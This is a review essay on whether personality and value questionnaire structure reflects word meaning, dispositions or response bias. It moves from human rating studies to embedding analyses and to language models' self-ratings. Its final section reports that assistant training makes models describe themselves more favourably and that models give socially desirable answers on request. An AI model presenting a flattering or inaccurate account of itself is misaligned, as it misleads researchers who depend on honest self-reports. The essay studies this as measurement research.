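In *How relevant is a semantic similarity interpretation of personality ratings?* (1979), Block, Weiss and Thorne challenged the behaviour categories. They argued that how researchers define a behaviour affects what it correlates with, so the definitions may explain a poor match with the ratings. They also argued that counting acts is not enough to measure a complex psychological concept. For instance, a gentle correction and a public humiliation each add one to the count for "criticises", but someone who saw both would rate the two speakers very differently.

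Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed the seven studies as part of their reply to this article. They called the criticism of frequency counts "true but beside the point". They wrote that they weren't building a personality test and that, without simple and direct measures, nobody could tell whether memory distorts anything.

This answer is fair only if the simple measure is unbiased, and Romer and Revelle argue that it is biased. Observers in these studies typically put each act into the one category that fits best. Someone who says "you might try the other door" is both advising and suggesting, but the observer records only one. When the same observer later rates that person from memory on a seven-point scale, the ratings for advising and suggesting can both go up.

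In the 1980 family study, advising and suggesting correlated at .00 in the immediate records and at .51 in the later ratings. Across all pairs of categories with similar meanings, the average correlations were −.17 and .31. Shweder and D'Andrade let observers record several categories for one act, but Romer and Revelle suspect from these numbers that the observers seldom did.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Psychologists often arrange eight interpersonal traits in a circle: dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. In the ideal circle, neighbours correlate at .71, traits a quarter of the circle apart at 0, and opposites at −1. Suppose eight people each perform one act, and each act is a perfect example of a different trait.

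If the observer records only the best-fitting trait, each trait gets a single 1 and seven 0s. Any two traits then correlate at −1/7, or about −.14, so dominance is no more closely related to arrogance than to submissiveness.

Now let the observer score every act on every trait, with 2 for the best fit, 1 for its neighbours on the circle, and so on down to −2 for the opposite. Going round the circle, the eight people get these scores:

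| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dominant | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| arrogant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The products of the two rows add up to 8, and the squares in each row add up to 12, so the correlation is 8/12, or .67. This is close to the ideal .71, and opposites now correlate at −1, even though the people did exactly the same things in both cases.

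### Romer and Revelle's experiment

Romer and Revelle then tried both kinds of recording on human observers. They wrote four one-line descriptions of each of eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting." The adjectives used for each man all belonged to one of eight traits. Eight graduate students in psychology read the descriptions on a screen in mixed order. Four picked the trait that best fitted each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits from 1 to 7. All eight students then rated every man from memory on all eight traits.

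| Match between | Seven earlier studies | One trait per description | Ratings on all eight traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and meaning | .75 | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate record and meaning | .26 | .40 | .71 |
| Immediate record and memory | .25 | .45 | .91 |

Observers who picked one trait reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had taken as evidence of distortion. The pattern vanished when observers rated all eight traits, and the immediate records then matched word meaning slightly better than the memories did. The two methods were about equally reliable (average alphas of .85 and .91), so random error doesn't explain the difference.

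Romer and Revelle propose that word meaning affects how people first interpret what they see, and that memory then preserves the interpretation. If so, the correlation between memory and meaning should equal the product of the other two correlations, .71 × .91, or .65. It was .63, so a separate effect of meaning on memory isn't needed to explain it.

The experiment shows that the method of recording can create the appearance of distortion. But it can't show that dominant people in the real world are also arrogant, because the invented men had no behaviour apart from the adjectives, so only word meaning could have made their traits correlate. Each man was also perfectly consistent, unlike real people, and there were only four observers per method.

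The conclusion about memory is also weaker because Romer and Revelle took their meaning matrix from the theoretical circle instead of asking the observers how similar they found the words. An observer with an unusual understanding of "unassuming" would depart from the circle in the same way both times, which would make the immediate record and the ratings from memory match more closely, even if memory contributed nothing.

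The other detail concerns an observer who rated all eight traits. The observer's ratings of the men from memory correlated at only .11 with the ones made immediately, so they carried almost no information about who had done what. Yet the correlations between traits matched the earlier ones at .92. Romer and Revelle conclude that recovering the structure doesn't depend on accurate memory. That is true, but it also supports the word-meaning view. Unless the observer remembered eight characters and mixed up their names, the structure must have come from something other than memory of the men, most obviously the meaning of the words.

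*Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1987) avoids the earlier experiment's most serious weakness, its invented people, by using real behaviour. Borkenau and Ostendorf videotaped eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched all of each discussion before estimating how often each man had behaved in each of 16 ways. Four other judges coded every act immediately after seeing it. Two assigned each act to exactly one of the 16 categories, and two rated how typical it was of each category. The typicality ratings matched the pattern in the later estimates substantially better than the single-category choices did. Borkenau and Ostendorf call this "systematic overlap" rather than systematic distortion.

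### When ratings follow meaning and are still correct

Romer and Revelle also argue more generally that a match between ratings and word meaning can be a sign that raters use the words properly. They compare rating people to measuring rectangles. A rectangle's length and width are independent by definition, so measurements of many varied rectangles should show no correlation between the two, and a correlation would be a reason to suspect the instrument. Likewise, a rater who calls someone friendly should be less inclined to call that person hostile. A rater who ignored such relations between words would have misunderstood the questions.

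It seems right that ratings can follow word meaning and still be accurate, so critics of model questionnaires can't infer that ratings are inaccurate just because they follow word meaning. But a correlation that follows from word meaning alone is not a finding about the people being rated. Similarly, temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly by definition. Thermometers can still be accurate, but the correlation is not a discovery about the weather.

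The point can be made precise. Let $x_k$ be how often a person performs acts of kind $k$, and let $s_{jk}$ be how well an act of that kind fits trait word $j$. An accurate rater who scores every act on every word would give the person a rating of

$$r_j = \sum_k s_{jk}\,x_k$$

Now suppose that people differ in how often they perform each kind of act, with variance $\sigma^2$, but that the different kinds of act are completely unrelated. Knowing how often someone interrupts would tell you nothing about how often they boast. The covariance between the ratings for words $i$ and $j$ is then

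$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = \sigma^2 \sum_k s_{ik}\,s_{jk}$$

The sum depends only on how the words overlap. The ratings would form neat factors that match the meaning matrix, and every rating would be correct, even though no general tendency links one kind of act to another. In the four-word example with "fair" and "just", the correlations came from either a lasting tendency or arbitrary answers. A third possibility is that respondents really differ and describe themselves correctly, but the factor comes from counting the same acts under several words.

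If people didn't differ at all, $\sigma^2$ would be zero and there would be nothing to correlate. Romer and Revelle state that their argument assumes stable differences of some kind. They also accept that a trait requires consistency across situations, and that most studies of observed behaviour cover too few situations to establish that consistency.

GPLA is vulnerable to this problem because its labelling model uses graded recording, scoring each statement on every value. Romer and Revelle's argument would support the individual labels, but not inferring an underlying value from correlations between them.

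### Adjectives and verbs

The type of word matters a great deal. *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* (Semin and Greenslade, 1985) distinguishes verbs for concrete acts, such as "laugh" or "smoke", from adjectives that interpret a person, such as "impulsive". Its example is someone who puts caviar in a bag in a supermarket, pockets something else and walks out past the cashier with a joke. An observer can record each of these acts without interpreting them. Calling the person dishonest is an interpretation, and it would be wrong if the person owned the shop.

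In their experiment, 225 students in Mannheim imagined a typical introvert, a typical extravert or just "a person", either in everyday life or in one of four settings: a pub, a seminar, an ice hockey match or a demonstration. They estimated how often this person would do each of ten things, and then how well six adjectives described the person. Thirty other students judged how similar the words were in meaning.

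Averaged over the 15 combinations of person and setting, similarity in meaning correlated at .83 with the pattern in the adjective ratings (about 69% of the variance) but at only .24 with the pattern in the verb ratings (about 6%). The verb ratings also changed with the setting, while the adjective ratings mostly didn't.

Semin and Greenslade conclude that Shweder and D'Andrade mistook a property of adjectives for a defect in human thinking. That may be too strong, because six adjectives make only 15 pairs, and nobody observed any behaviour, so the low figure for verbs doesn't show that the verb ratings were accurate. Still, the difference between adjectives and verbs is large. It should worry anyone who builds value dimensions from words like "fairness", "integrity" and "wisdom", which are at least as abstract as the adjectives. Asking a model how often it refuses requests or corrects its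 users would probably reduce the influence of word meaning on its answers, though those answers could still be wrong.

### When word meaning predicts behaviour

Shweder and D'Andrade's argument depends on word meaning being a poor guide to behaviour, because otherwise relying on it wouldn't distort personality ratings. Several later results suggest that it can be quite a good guide.

Semin and Krahé asked 60 students how similar in meaning various pairs of behaviours were, such as keeping a neat desk and taking thorough class notes. Earlier studies had measured how strongly these behaviours correlated in people. The students' average judgements correlated with these measurements at .86 for conscientiousness, .68 for friendliness and .61 for extraversion. Telling a new group of students that the statements came from 5 or 30 days of observation made no significant difference, which suggests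 that the students were judging the words rather than estimating how consistent people are.

Each trait had only seven pairs, and the researchers who first assembled them had chosen pairs that ranged from unrelated to strongly related. Choosing pairs this way gives higher correlations than choosing them at random would. Even so, the result is the opposite of what systematic distortion predicts.

*Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987) also found implicit personality theories largely accurate. Borkenau and Ostendorf asked judges how likely someone who behaves in one way is to behave in another. The judges' beliefs closely matched the correlations between behaviors, both in immediate records of videotaped discussions and in later estimates. However, the judges made too little allowance for base rates. If nearly everyone in a discussion asks questions, someone who jokes will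 almost certainly ask questions too, whether or not the two behaviors are related.

Language may track behaviour so well because people shaped the vocabulary by watching one another, as the lexical hypothesis suggests. Semin and Krahé argue instead that researchers must decide which behaviours count as signs of conscientiousness before observing them, and do so by asking themselves what the word means. Researchers have no other basis for grouping neat bed-making with regular class attendance. If this is right, meaning and behaviour match partly because researchers seldom measure behaviours that the vocabulary doesn't already connect.

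The first explanation is less reassuring for language models than for people. A belief about which traits go together can be accurate for the population it came from and wrong for the individual who holds it. Shepard and Cooper (1992) found that when colour-blind people judge how similar colour *names* are, their answers reproduce the normal colour circle, including distinctions between hues they can't see. They have learned these relations from other people's speech, and the circle doesn't describe their own vision. A model could similarly have learned an accurate map of human character that has little to do with how its own behaviours group together.

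### Where ratings of people depart from meaning

If raters only applied word meanings, ratings of people would have the same structure as judgements about words. Peabody and Goldberg compared the two on the same 57 scales, such as bold–timid and warm–cold. Students at two American colleges used the scales to describe themselves, and some also described one acquaintance they liked and one they didn't. The judgements of meaning came from the four students in Peabody's 1987 study.

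Peabody and Goldberg found that factors from judgements of meaning resembled factors from ratings of real people about as closely as factors from different sets of those ratings resembled each other. They measured this with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the loadings of two factors are proportional. It averaged about .75 in both comparisons.

The individual correlations suggest otherwise. In meaning, "sociable" is almost the same as "warm" (.84) and has little to do with "bold" (.18). In ratings of people, being sociable correlates at .31 with being warm and at .36 with being bold. Ratings are noisier than judgements of meaning, which could explain the weaker correlation with warmth but not the stronger one with boldness. The raters seem to have noticed, or believed, something about sociable people that isn't part of the word's meaning.

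The correlations also depend on whom the raters describe. Among the 14 scales for warmth, kindness and similar qualities, the average correlation was .29 when Peabody and Goldberg analysed liked and disliked acquaintances separately and .59 when they pooled them, although the words meant the same thing in both cases. Part of this increase must come from raters giving people they dislike bad marks for everything, so it doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate.

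The small Values factor from Peabody's study, made up of honest–dishonest, moral–immoral and fair–unfair, didn't appear in any of the ratings of people. Those scales went with agreeableness and conscientiousness instead. Word meaning can therefore produce a separate integrity or morality factor without any respondents, which ratings of real people may not show. ValueLex's Integrity dimension, which also includes fairness, looks a lot like this factor. But the judgements of meaning came from only four judges, so the resemblance is little more than a reason to suspect that ValueLex's dimension reflects word meaning.

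### Agreement about particular people

The strongest evidence that human ratings contain real information comes from agreement between raters, not from the factor structure. McCrae and Costa reported in 1987 that different people's ratings of the same person on the five factors correlated at .30 to .65, and that average peer ratings correlated with the person's own at .25 to .62. A shared vocabulary can't produce this agreement, because two raters who knew only English would know that talkative and quiet are opposites but would have no reason to agree that a particular neighbour is talkative. Gossip and shared stereotypes about appearance could explain some of the agreement, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because raters agree more when they know the person better.

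This evidence supports the scores, but the dispute over structure ended less decisively. After the videotape studies, it is hard to maintain that people can't tell which behaviours go together. It is equally hard to treat a set of factors as evidence for traits when strangers' ratings yield the same factors. Neither side showed that distinct acts, recorded in different situations and without overlapping labels, group together as the factors imply.

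Language models' self-ratings have a weaker initial claim to reflect dispositions than human ratings did. Shweder and D'Andrade attributed the pattern in human ratings to overburdened memories, but the word-meaning explanation of model ratings requires only that a model has learned how people use words and has no better information about itself. Researchers would have to examine the models' scores to find out whether models have better information, and another clean set of factors wouldn't help.

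## How much of the structure can be recovered from wording alone

Researchers can test the word-meaning reading without having any person or model answer a questionnaire. If value dimensions come from what the items mean, they should be recoverable from the text alone. The four students in Peabody's 1987 study ran a small version of this test when they judged trait words without describing anyone. Embeddings allow researchers to run it on whole questionnaires. Pellert and colleagues embedded all 57 items of a standard values questionnaire in under 20 minutes on a 2018 laptop.

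### Factor analysis without respondents

An embedding model turns each item into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Researchers usually compare two items by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Computing it for every pair of items gives a table with the same form as a correlation matrix, and researchers can run factor analysis on it as if the similarities were correlations. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review this approach in *semanticfa* and call it semantic factor analysis.

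Embeddings can take the place of survey ratings because both represent an item as a list of numbers. The survey list has one number for each respondent, and the embedding list has one for each coordinate. "Fair" and "just" correlate in a survey because most people give them similar ratings. They correlate in an embedding because they have similar values on thousands of coordinates, which the model learned from the contexts in which people use the words.

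Embedding similarity can fail to identify opposites, however. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, give an example from a widely used embedding model. "I am the life of the party" had a similarity of .32 with "I make friends easily" and .35 with "I keep in the background", although people who agree with the first statement tend to disagree with the last. Short statements about a person's character are linguistically similar, which raises the similarity of every pair. Schwartz's circle can't appear in such data because it requires conflicting values to correlate negatively.

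Pellert and colleagues correct for this by averaging the embeddings of all the items and subtracting the average from each one:

$$y_i' = y_i-\frac{1}{57}\sum_{k=1}^{57} y_k$$

Suppose two items have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first number represents what the items share, such as being short sentences about what matters to somebody, and the second represents each item's specific meaning. The dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine is .8 and the items look like near-synonyms. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), from each leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

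This always happens with only two items, whatever they mean, so a third makes the example more informative. If the third item is (3, 0.8), the average is about (3, 0.27), and the second coordinates become 0.73, −1.27 and 0.53. The first and third items now have a cosine of 1 with each other, and each has a cosine of −1 with the second. In a set of any size, the corrected vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarities. Negative similarities alone are therefore no evidence for Schwartz's circle, and the relevant evidence is which pairs are negative.

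Each coordinate stands in for a respondent, so subtracting the average item amounts to subtracting each respondent's average rating, the usual correction in survey research for people who rate everything highly.

### Schwartz's values from text

Pellert and colleagues used the Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people in sentences such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time." Respondents rate how much they resemble each person. Three items measure each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. The researchers embedded the items with five models, applied the correction and averaged the three items for each value. They then correlated all 171 pairs of values and compared the results with correlations from people in 49 countries.

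With the best of the five models, the two sets of correlations correlated at .74, so the text accounts for 55% (.74²) of the variance in how strongly the human value dimensions relate to one another. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings also showed a rough circle. The values concerned with other people's welfare and with nature lay roughly opposite power, and self-direction lay opposite conformity. Stimulation was closer to hedonism than it is on the human map.

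The results varied a lot between embedding models. The last two columns of the table show the congruence between the text map and the human map on each axis, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the item vectors | Average alpha | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | .77 | .88 | .82 |
| Gemini embedding | .64 | .72 | .78 |
| Jina | .67 | .37 | .78 |
| KaLM | .67 | .61 | .57 |
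| mpnet-personality | .57 | .53 | .26 |
| Human ratings | .70 | | |

Random vectors gave an average alpha of −.05, while the best embedding model gave .77, higher than the human figure. A values questionnaire can therefore pass the conventional test of internal consistency without anyone having answered it.

The claim that text "recovers" Schwartz's dimensions needs qualifying. Pellert and colleagues took the 19 groups of three items from Schwartz's scoring key, so they tested whether text reproduces the relations among his values, not whether 19 values, or any other number, would emerge from the text without the key. The .74 also comes from the embedding model that matched the human data best.

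Another worry is that the questionnaire is available online and may have been in the models' training text, together with papers explaining which values are neighbours. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct. That is only partly reassuring, since an embedding model can place two sentences close together because they appeared under the same heading in its training text, even with no information about the study's purpose.

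Rewording the items is one way to check whether the recovered structure depends on memorised or repeated phrases. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, had a language model write 30 paraphrases of each item in three surveys, banned the surveys' stock phrases, and averaged the embeddings of the paraphrases. The items still grouped by their intended factors. None of the three was a values questionnaire, and paraphrasing wouldn't remove anything a model had learned about the underlying theory. But the result makes it unlikely that shared phrases explain most of the structure recovered from embeddings.

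### Personality traits and attitudes at work

Researchers have run similar tests on other kinds of questionnaire, and the results range from almost no match to a very close one.

Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, used older text algorithms to predict correlations in surveys about leadership and work. Their algorithms accounted for 79% of the variance in correlations between items when 1,649 employees of a financial company rated their managers, and for 53% and 47% in two other samples. The 79% figure depends partly on leadership theory. The algorithms couldn't distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so the team used theory to decide in advance which pairs of items should correlate negatively.

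The same algorithms explained only 0.4% of the variance in a personality test that 5,332 students took. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a weak result, because some personality tests deliberately sample a wide range of content instead of rephrasing one idea. This explanation is reasonable, but the older algorithms were probably also too crude, since newer embeddings find structure in personality items.

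Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, inserted each of 435 trait adjectives into a sentence about someone's personality that also had two blanks, and recorded how a language model represented the blanks. They compared the results with 899 sets of ratings that people had given of themselves or others. The first three components matched the human ones at .89, .79 and .79, and corresponded roughly to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. None of the 18 language models they tried produced separate factors for neuroticism or intellect.

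Yanitski and Westbury got a very different ranking from 50 personality statements, which they compared with answers from 874,434 people. Openness, which other researchers call intellect, was the best match at .92, and agreeableness was the worst at .52. The two studies used different items, embedding models and rotations, so each result could be right for its own material. Because the results differ, researchers can't assume that text yields a single semantic structure of personality.

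Hommel and Arslan report the most accurate predictions. In their preregistered test, 387 people answered 246 items on personality, attitudes, mental health, social psychology and work. The model's predictions correlated at .59 with the observed correlations between single items and at .84 with those between whole scales. Scales are easier to predict because averaging several items reduces the effect of each sentence's peculiarities.

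These figures reflect more than wording, however, because Hommel and Arslan had trained the model on 74,339 correlations from people's answers to other items. Before this training, the same model's accuracy was only .33 for items and about .50 for scales. The trained model needs only text to make a new prediction, but much of its accuracy comes from training on how people respond. Such training also may not carry over between topics. The mpnet-personality model in the table was trained on people's answers to personality items and did worst on Schwartz's values, though it was also the smallest of the five.

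Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave language models personal stories and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives as a description of the writer. Five factors accounted for 74.3% of the variance in the log probabilities, and the team matched each factor to one of the Big Five.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4 wrote the stories from instructions that specified the author's Big Five traits, so the stories differed on those traits by design. The 74.3% also measures something different from Pellert and colleagues' 55%. It describes how well five factors summarise the models' own probabilities, and it would be just as high if those factors did not resemble human ones. The study does show that language models can infer personality from a story and express it in the usual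 trait vocabulary, which a model playing a character would also need to do.

### What a match between text and answers proves

Arnulf and colleagues illustrate the simplest way wording produces correlations. Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. If a survey ran all week, the two answers would correlate almost perfectly, but researchers would learn nothing about the respondents from the correlation. Arnulf and colleagues suggest that "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job" are linked in much the same way, though less closely.

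Text could also predict correlations because it reflects real differences between people. Embedding models learn from what people have written about one another. If anxious people often sleep badly, writers will mention worry and insomnia together, and sentences about the two will tend to get similar embeddings even though neither word is part of the other's meaning. "Wording alone" is therefore slightly misleading, because even without questionnaire responses, the models learn from what an enormous number of people have observed as well as from how they use words. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) concludes that language models capture much of the underlying structure of human belief systems, where views on different subjects often go together.

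Cutler and Condon favour this explanation. They think that most of what raters share is semantic, but they explicitly distinguish their finding from Shweder and D'Andrade's claim that ratings reflect the rater's ideas more than the person rated. In their view, the lexical hypothesis predicts that the vocabulary and the ratings will match. Romer and Revelle's defence of human raters also supports this explanation, because accurate ratings should follow word meaning too.

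Both readings therefore predict the match, which limits what it can prove. A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose someone starts out undecided between dispositions and word meaning. They think a clean set of value dimensions would appear 90% of the time if dispositions were responsible, but only 10% of the time if word meaning were. Finding the dimensions should then raise their confidence in dispositions from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the embedding studies persuade them that word meaning alone would produce the dimensions 80% of the time. The same finding should raise their confidence only to about 53%:

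$$\frac{.5\times.9}{.5\times.9+.5\times.8}\approx .53$$

The numbers are invented, but recovering the dimensions from text does remove most of the support they gave to dispositions, which leaves the question where it was before the factor analysis. It doesn't count against dispositions, because that would take separate evidence that models don't differ in these ways.

The lexical defence also supports human questionnaires more than questionnaires given to models, because it relies on real differences between people. Models could have learned the human pattern from text, much as colour-blind people learn the colour circle from other people's speech.

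The case for word meaning is still incomplete. The embedding studies show that the structure is present in text, but not that a chatbot relies on it when rating itself. Some models' answers don't reproduce the human factors at all, so learning the structure evidently doesn't guarantee that it will appear in a model's self-ratings.

### Why text can't predict a model's score

A correlation matrix does not show which model gave which ratings. Suppose ten models rate themselves on a list of value words, and a researcher swaps all the ratings of the model that scored highest on fairness with those of the model that scored lowest. Every correlation, eigenvalue and loading stays the same, as it would if every model rated itself one point higher on "fair". A researcher who could predict the whole matrix perfectly from the wording would therefore still not know which model rates itself as fairer,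 or how fair any of them rates itself.

Supporters of the semantic theory accept this. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, a later paper on Arnulf and colleagues' theory, states that the theory predicts the relations between items and is not claimed to predict score levels. Nobody can tell from the wording of "I like to work here" whether a particular employee will agree. The wording helps to predict the employee's next answer only once they have given the first.

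The embedding results neither support a model's score on a value dimension nor show that it is meaningless. They do help show how much a long scale adds, because if most of its items restate one another, agreement with 20 of them gives far fewer than 20 independent pieces of information about the model.

### The unexplained 45%

Pellert and colleagues' 55% may include real differences between people that writers have described, and the other 45% includes everything the embeddings missed, possibly some word meaning too. The two figures therefore don't show how much of human value structure comes from word meaning and how much comes from what people are like.

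The unexplained variance also depends on how well the embedding model captures meaning. Most of the other models in the table produced maps that fit the human one much less well. A worse embedding model would generally leave more variance unexplained, but that wouldn't mean people's dispositions had become more important. Suppose meaning completely determined the human pattern, and similarities between embeddings correlated at .74 with similarities in meaning as people understand them. The embeddings would still leave 45% of the variance unexplained. A correlation that low is plausible, because embeddings handle opposites badly.

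Pellert and colleagues suggest that the 45% may come from real differences in what the two kinds of data measure, noise in people's answers, and biases in the training text. Random noise probably contributes little, because the human correlations pool respondents from 49 countries. Response styles are harder to rule out. If many people tend to agree with whatever they read, pooling more of them won't remove the effect.

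Specific mismatches are more useful than the total. According to Yanitski and Westbury, Kojima and colleagues compared factors from Japanese item texts for 145 psychiatric symptoms with factors from people's answers. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the text, plausibly because they occur together in the body but people don't describe them in similar terms. Feng and colleagues report that the factors from the answers were also more strongly related to people's diagnostic histories than the factors from the text were. A result like this would show that answers contain something beyond word meaning, because the diagnoses come from outside the questionnaire. However, most of Schwartz's values have no external record as clear as a diagnosis.

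Without an outside measure, a mismatch is hard to interpret. The position of stimulation on Pellert and colleagues' map, for example, might reflect how people who seek excitement differ from people who seek pleasure, or a quirk of one embedding model. Yanitski and Westbury list three possible explanations for a mismatch: ambiguous items, reasons for answering that aren't stated in the wording, and a construct organised differently in behaviour than in language. Only the last would clearly favour dispositions. Their term for agreement between text and answers, "semantic-behavioral coherence", could mislead readers, because the behaviour is answering the questionnaire.

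The 45% describes people, since no language model answered the questionnaire. Even if researchers traced all of it to lasting differences in how people behave, they would learn nothing about how models differ. To get a comparable figure for models, they would need to correlate values across the answers of many separately trained models.

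## The case for response habits and trained self-presentation

Several teams have given the same questionnaires to dozens or even hundreds of separately trained models and compared their answers. Most of these questionnaires measure personality traits rather than values. The dimensions found in human answers mostly fail to appear in the models' answers, which is a problem for both the disposition reading and the word-meaning reading.

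The third interpretation is that the answers reflect either response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, or a character that developers have trained the model to present. Either can make a model's answers consistent, but researchers need different tests to detect each one.

### Separating a trait from a preference for high or low numbers

Reverse-keyed items reveal response bias. On a scale for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool" indicates less. An anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent who gives high ratings regardless of content will agree with both.

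Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models, 46 of them with public weights and 10 proprietary. Each model answered 29 instruments: five scales for the Big Five, taken from a 300-item inventory, and 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

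$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary (forward-keyed) items and −1 for reversed ones. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them the same way.

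Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so on a five-point scale a respondent's mean answer is about $\theta + b$ on forward items and $6 - \theta + b$ on reversed items. Suppose a model taking an anxiety questionnaire averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reversed items. Half the difference between these means plus the midpoint of 3 gives a trait score $\theta$ of 3.4, and half their sum minus the midpoint gives a bias $b$ of 0.8. The model would look anxious, at 4.2, if the questionnaire had only the forward items, and calm, at 2.6, if it had only the reversed items, rescored so that higher numbers mean more anxiety.

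The same logic works across a whole group of respondents. If traits and biases are independent, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the covariance between the forward and reversed means is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

A negative correlation between the two means therefore indicates that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in bias. Each mean has variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so the correlation is

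$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the 56 models. The bias share is (1 − .82)/2 = .09 for people and (1 + .68)/2 = .84 for models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

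Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Leaving them out lowers the neuroticism correlation to +.59, which still puts the bias share at about .80. The result also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped reversed items that contain a negation, so trouble with negation doesn't explain it.

These shares describe differences between models, so 84% doesn't mean that bias makes up 84% of each answer. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, even a tiny bias would account for nearly all the differences between the models' answers about calmness.

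Response habits and trained self-presentation probably explain part of the result. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was no larger than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Size made little difference among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

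*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a later audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found a related weakness in every model it tested. The models distinguished between forward and reversed wording less sharply than people did.

### Why biased answers look reliable

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Before calculating internal consistency, researchers flip the answers to reversed items so that high numbers always mean more of the trait. If bias alone determines the answers, every pair of items on a ten-item scale with no reversed items correlates at 1. If five of the items are reversed, 20 of the 45 pairs correlate at 1 and the other 25 at −1, so the average correlation is −5/45, or about −.11.

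Meyer and colleagues found that, in language models, the average correlation between an instrument's items fell as the proportion of reversed items rose (r = −.95 across the 29 instruments). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero, and one choice task had an alpha of −.52. In people, the corresponding correlation was −.41, and balanced scales stayed consistent. The correlation for models stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten variations of the procedure, such as flipping the order of the options or showing a model its earlier answers.

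An alpha of .9 on a scale without reversed items is therefore almost no evidence that models have the trait. Work with embeddings had already shown that a questionnaire can reach a high alpha without any respondents, because its items are similar in meaning. Alpha can also be high because respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the item's content.

Some of the 24 risk instruments measure choices rather than self-descriptions, but a preference for certain labels can distort these too. If the risky gamble is always labeled "B", a model that prefers "B" will look like a risk-taker. So a simple choice task isn't automatically a good check on self-ratings.

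The cause of the bias is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found biases towards both agreeing and disagreeing, which are hard to explain by developers' efforts to make models agreeable, since those should push every model towards agreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that the first study to look for yes-saying in models found no consistent pattern.

### What training adds to self-descriptions

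Trained self-presentation depends on what an item says, unlike a preference for high numbers. A model that has learned to seem calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". Meyer and colleagues point out that their decomposition would count this as a trait. And if training had the same effect on every model, it would change the average answers without creating differences between models. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how much self-presentation matters.

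The most direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Zierahn and colleagues found that this training shifts Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits, and that four of the five traits merged, correlating at .92 or more. Differences in how favourably models present themselves could produce these correlations, since a model that describes itself more favourably will rate itself as more agreeable, conscientious, open and calm. A response bias could also have contributed.

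Questionnaire answers can shift in this way. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, asking for a good impression moved scores in the desirable direction for every model on every trait, 45 comparisons in all. This shows that models can identify which answers look good and give them on request, but not how much they do so by default.

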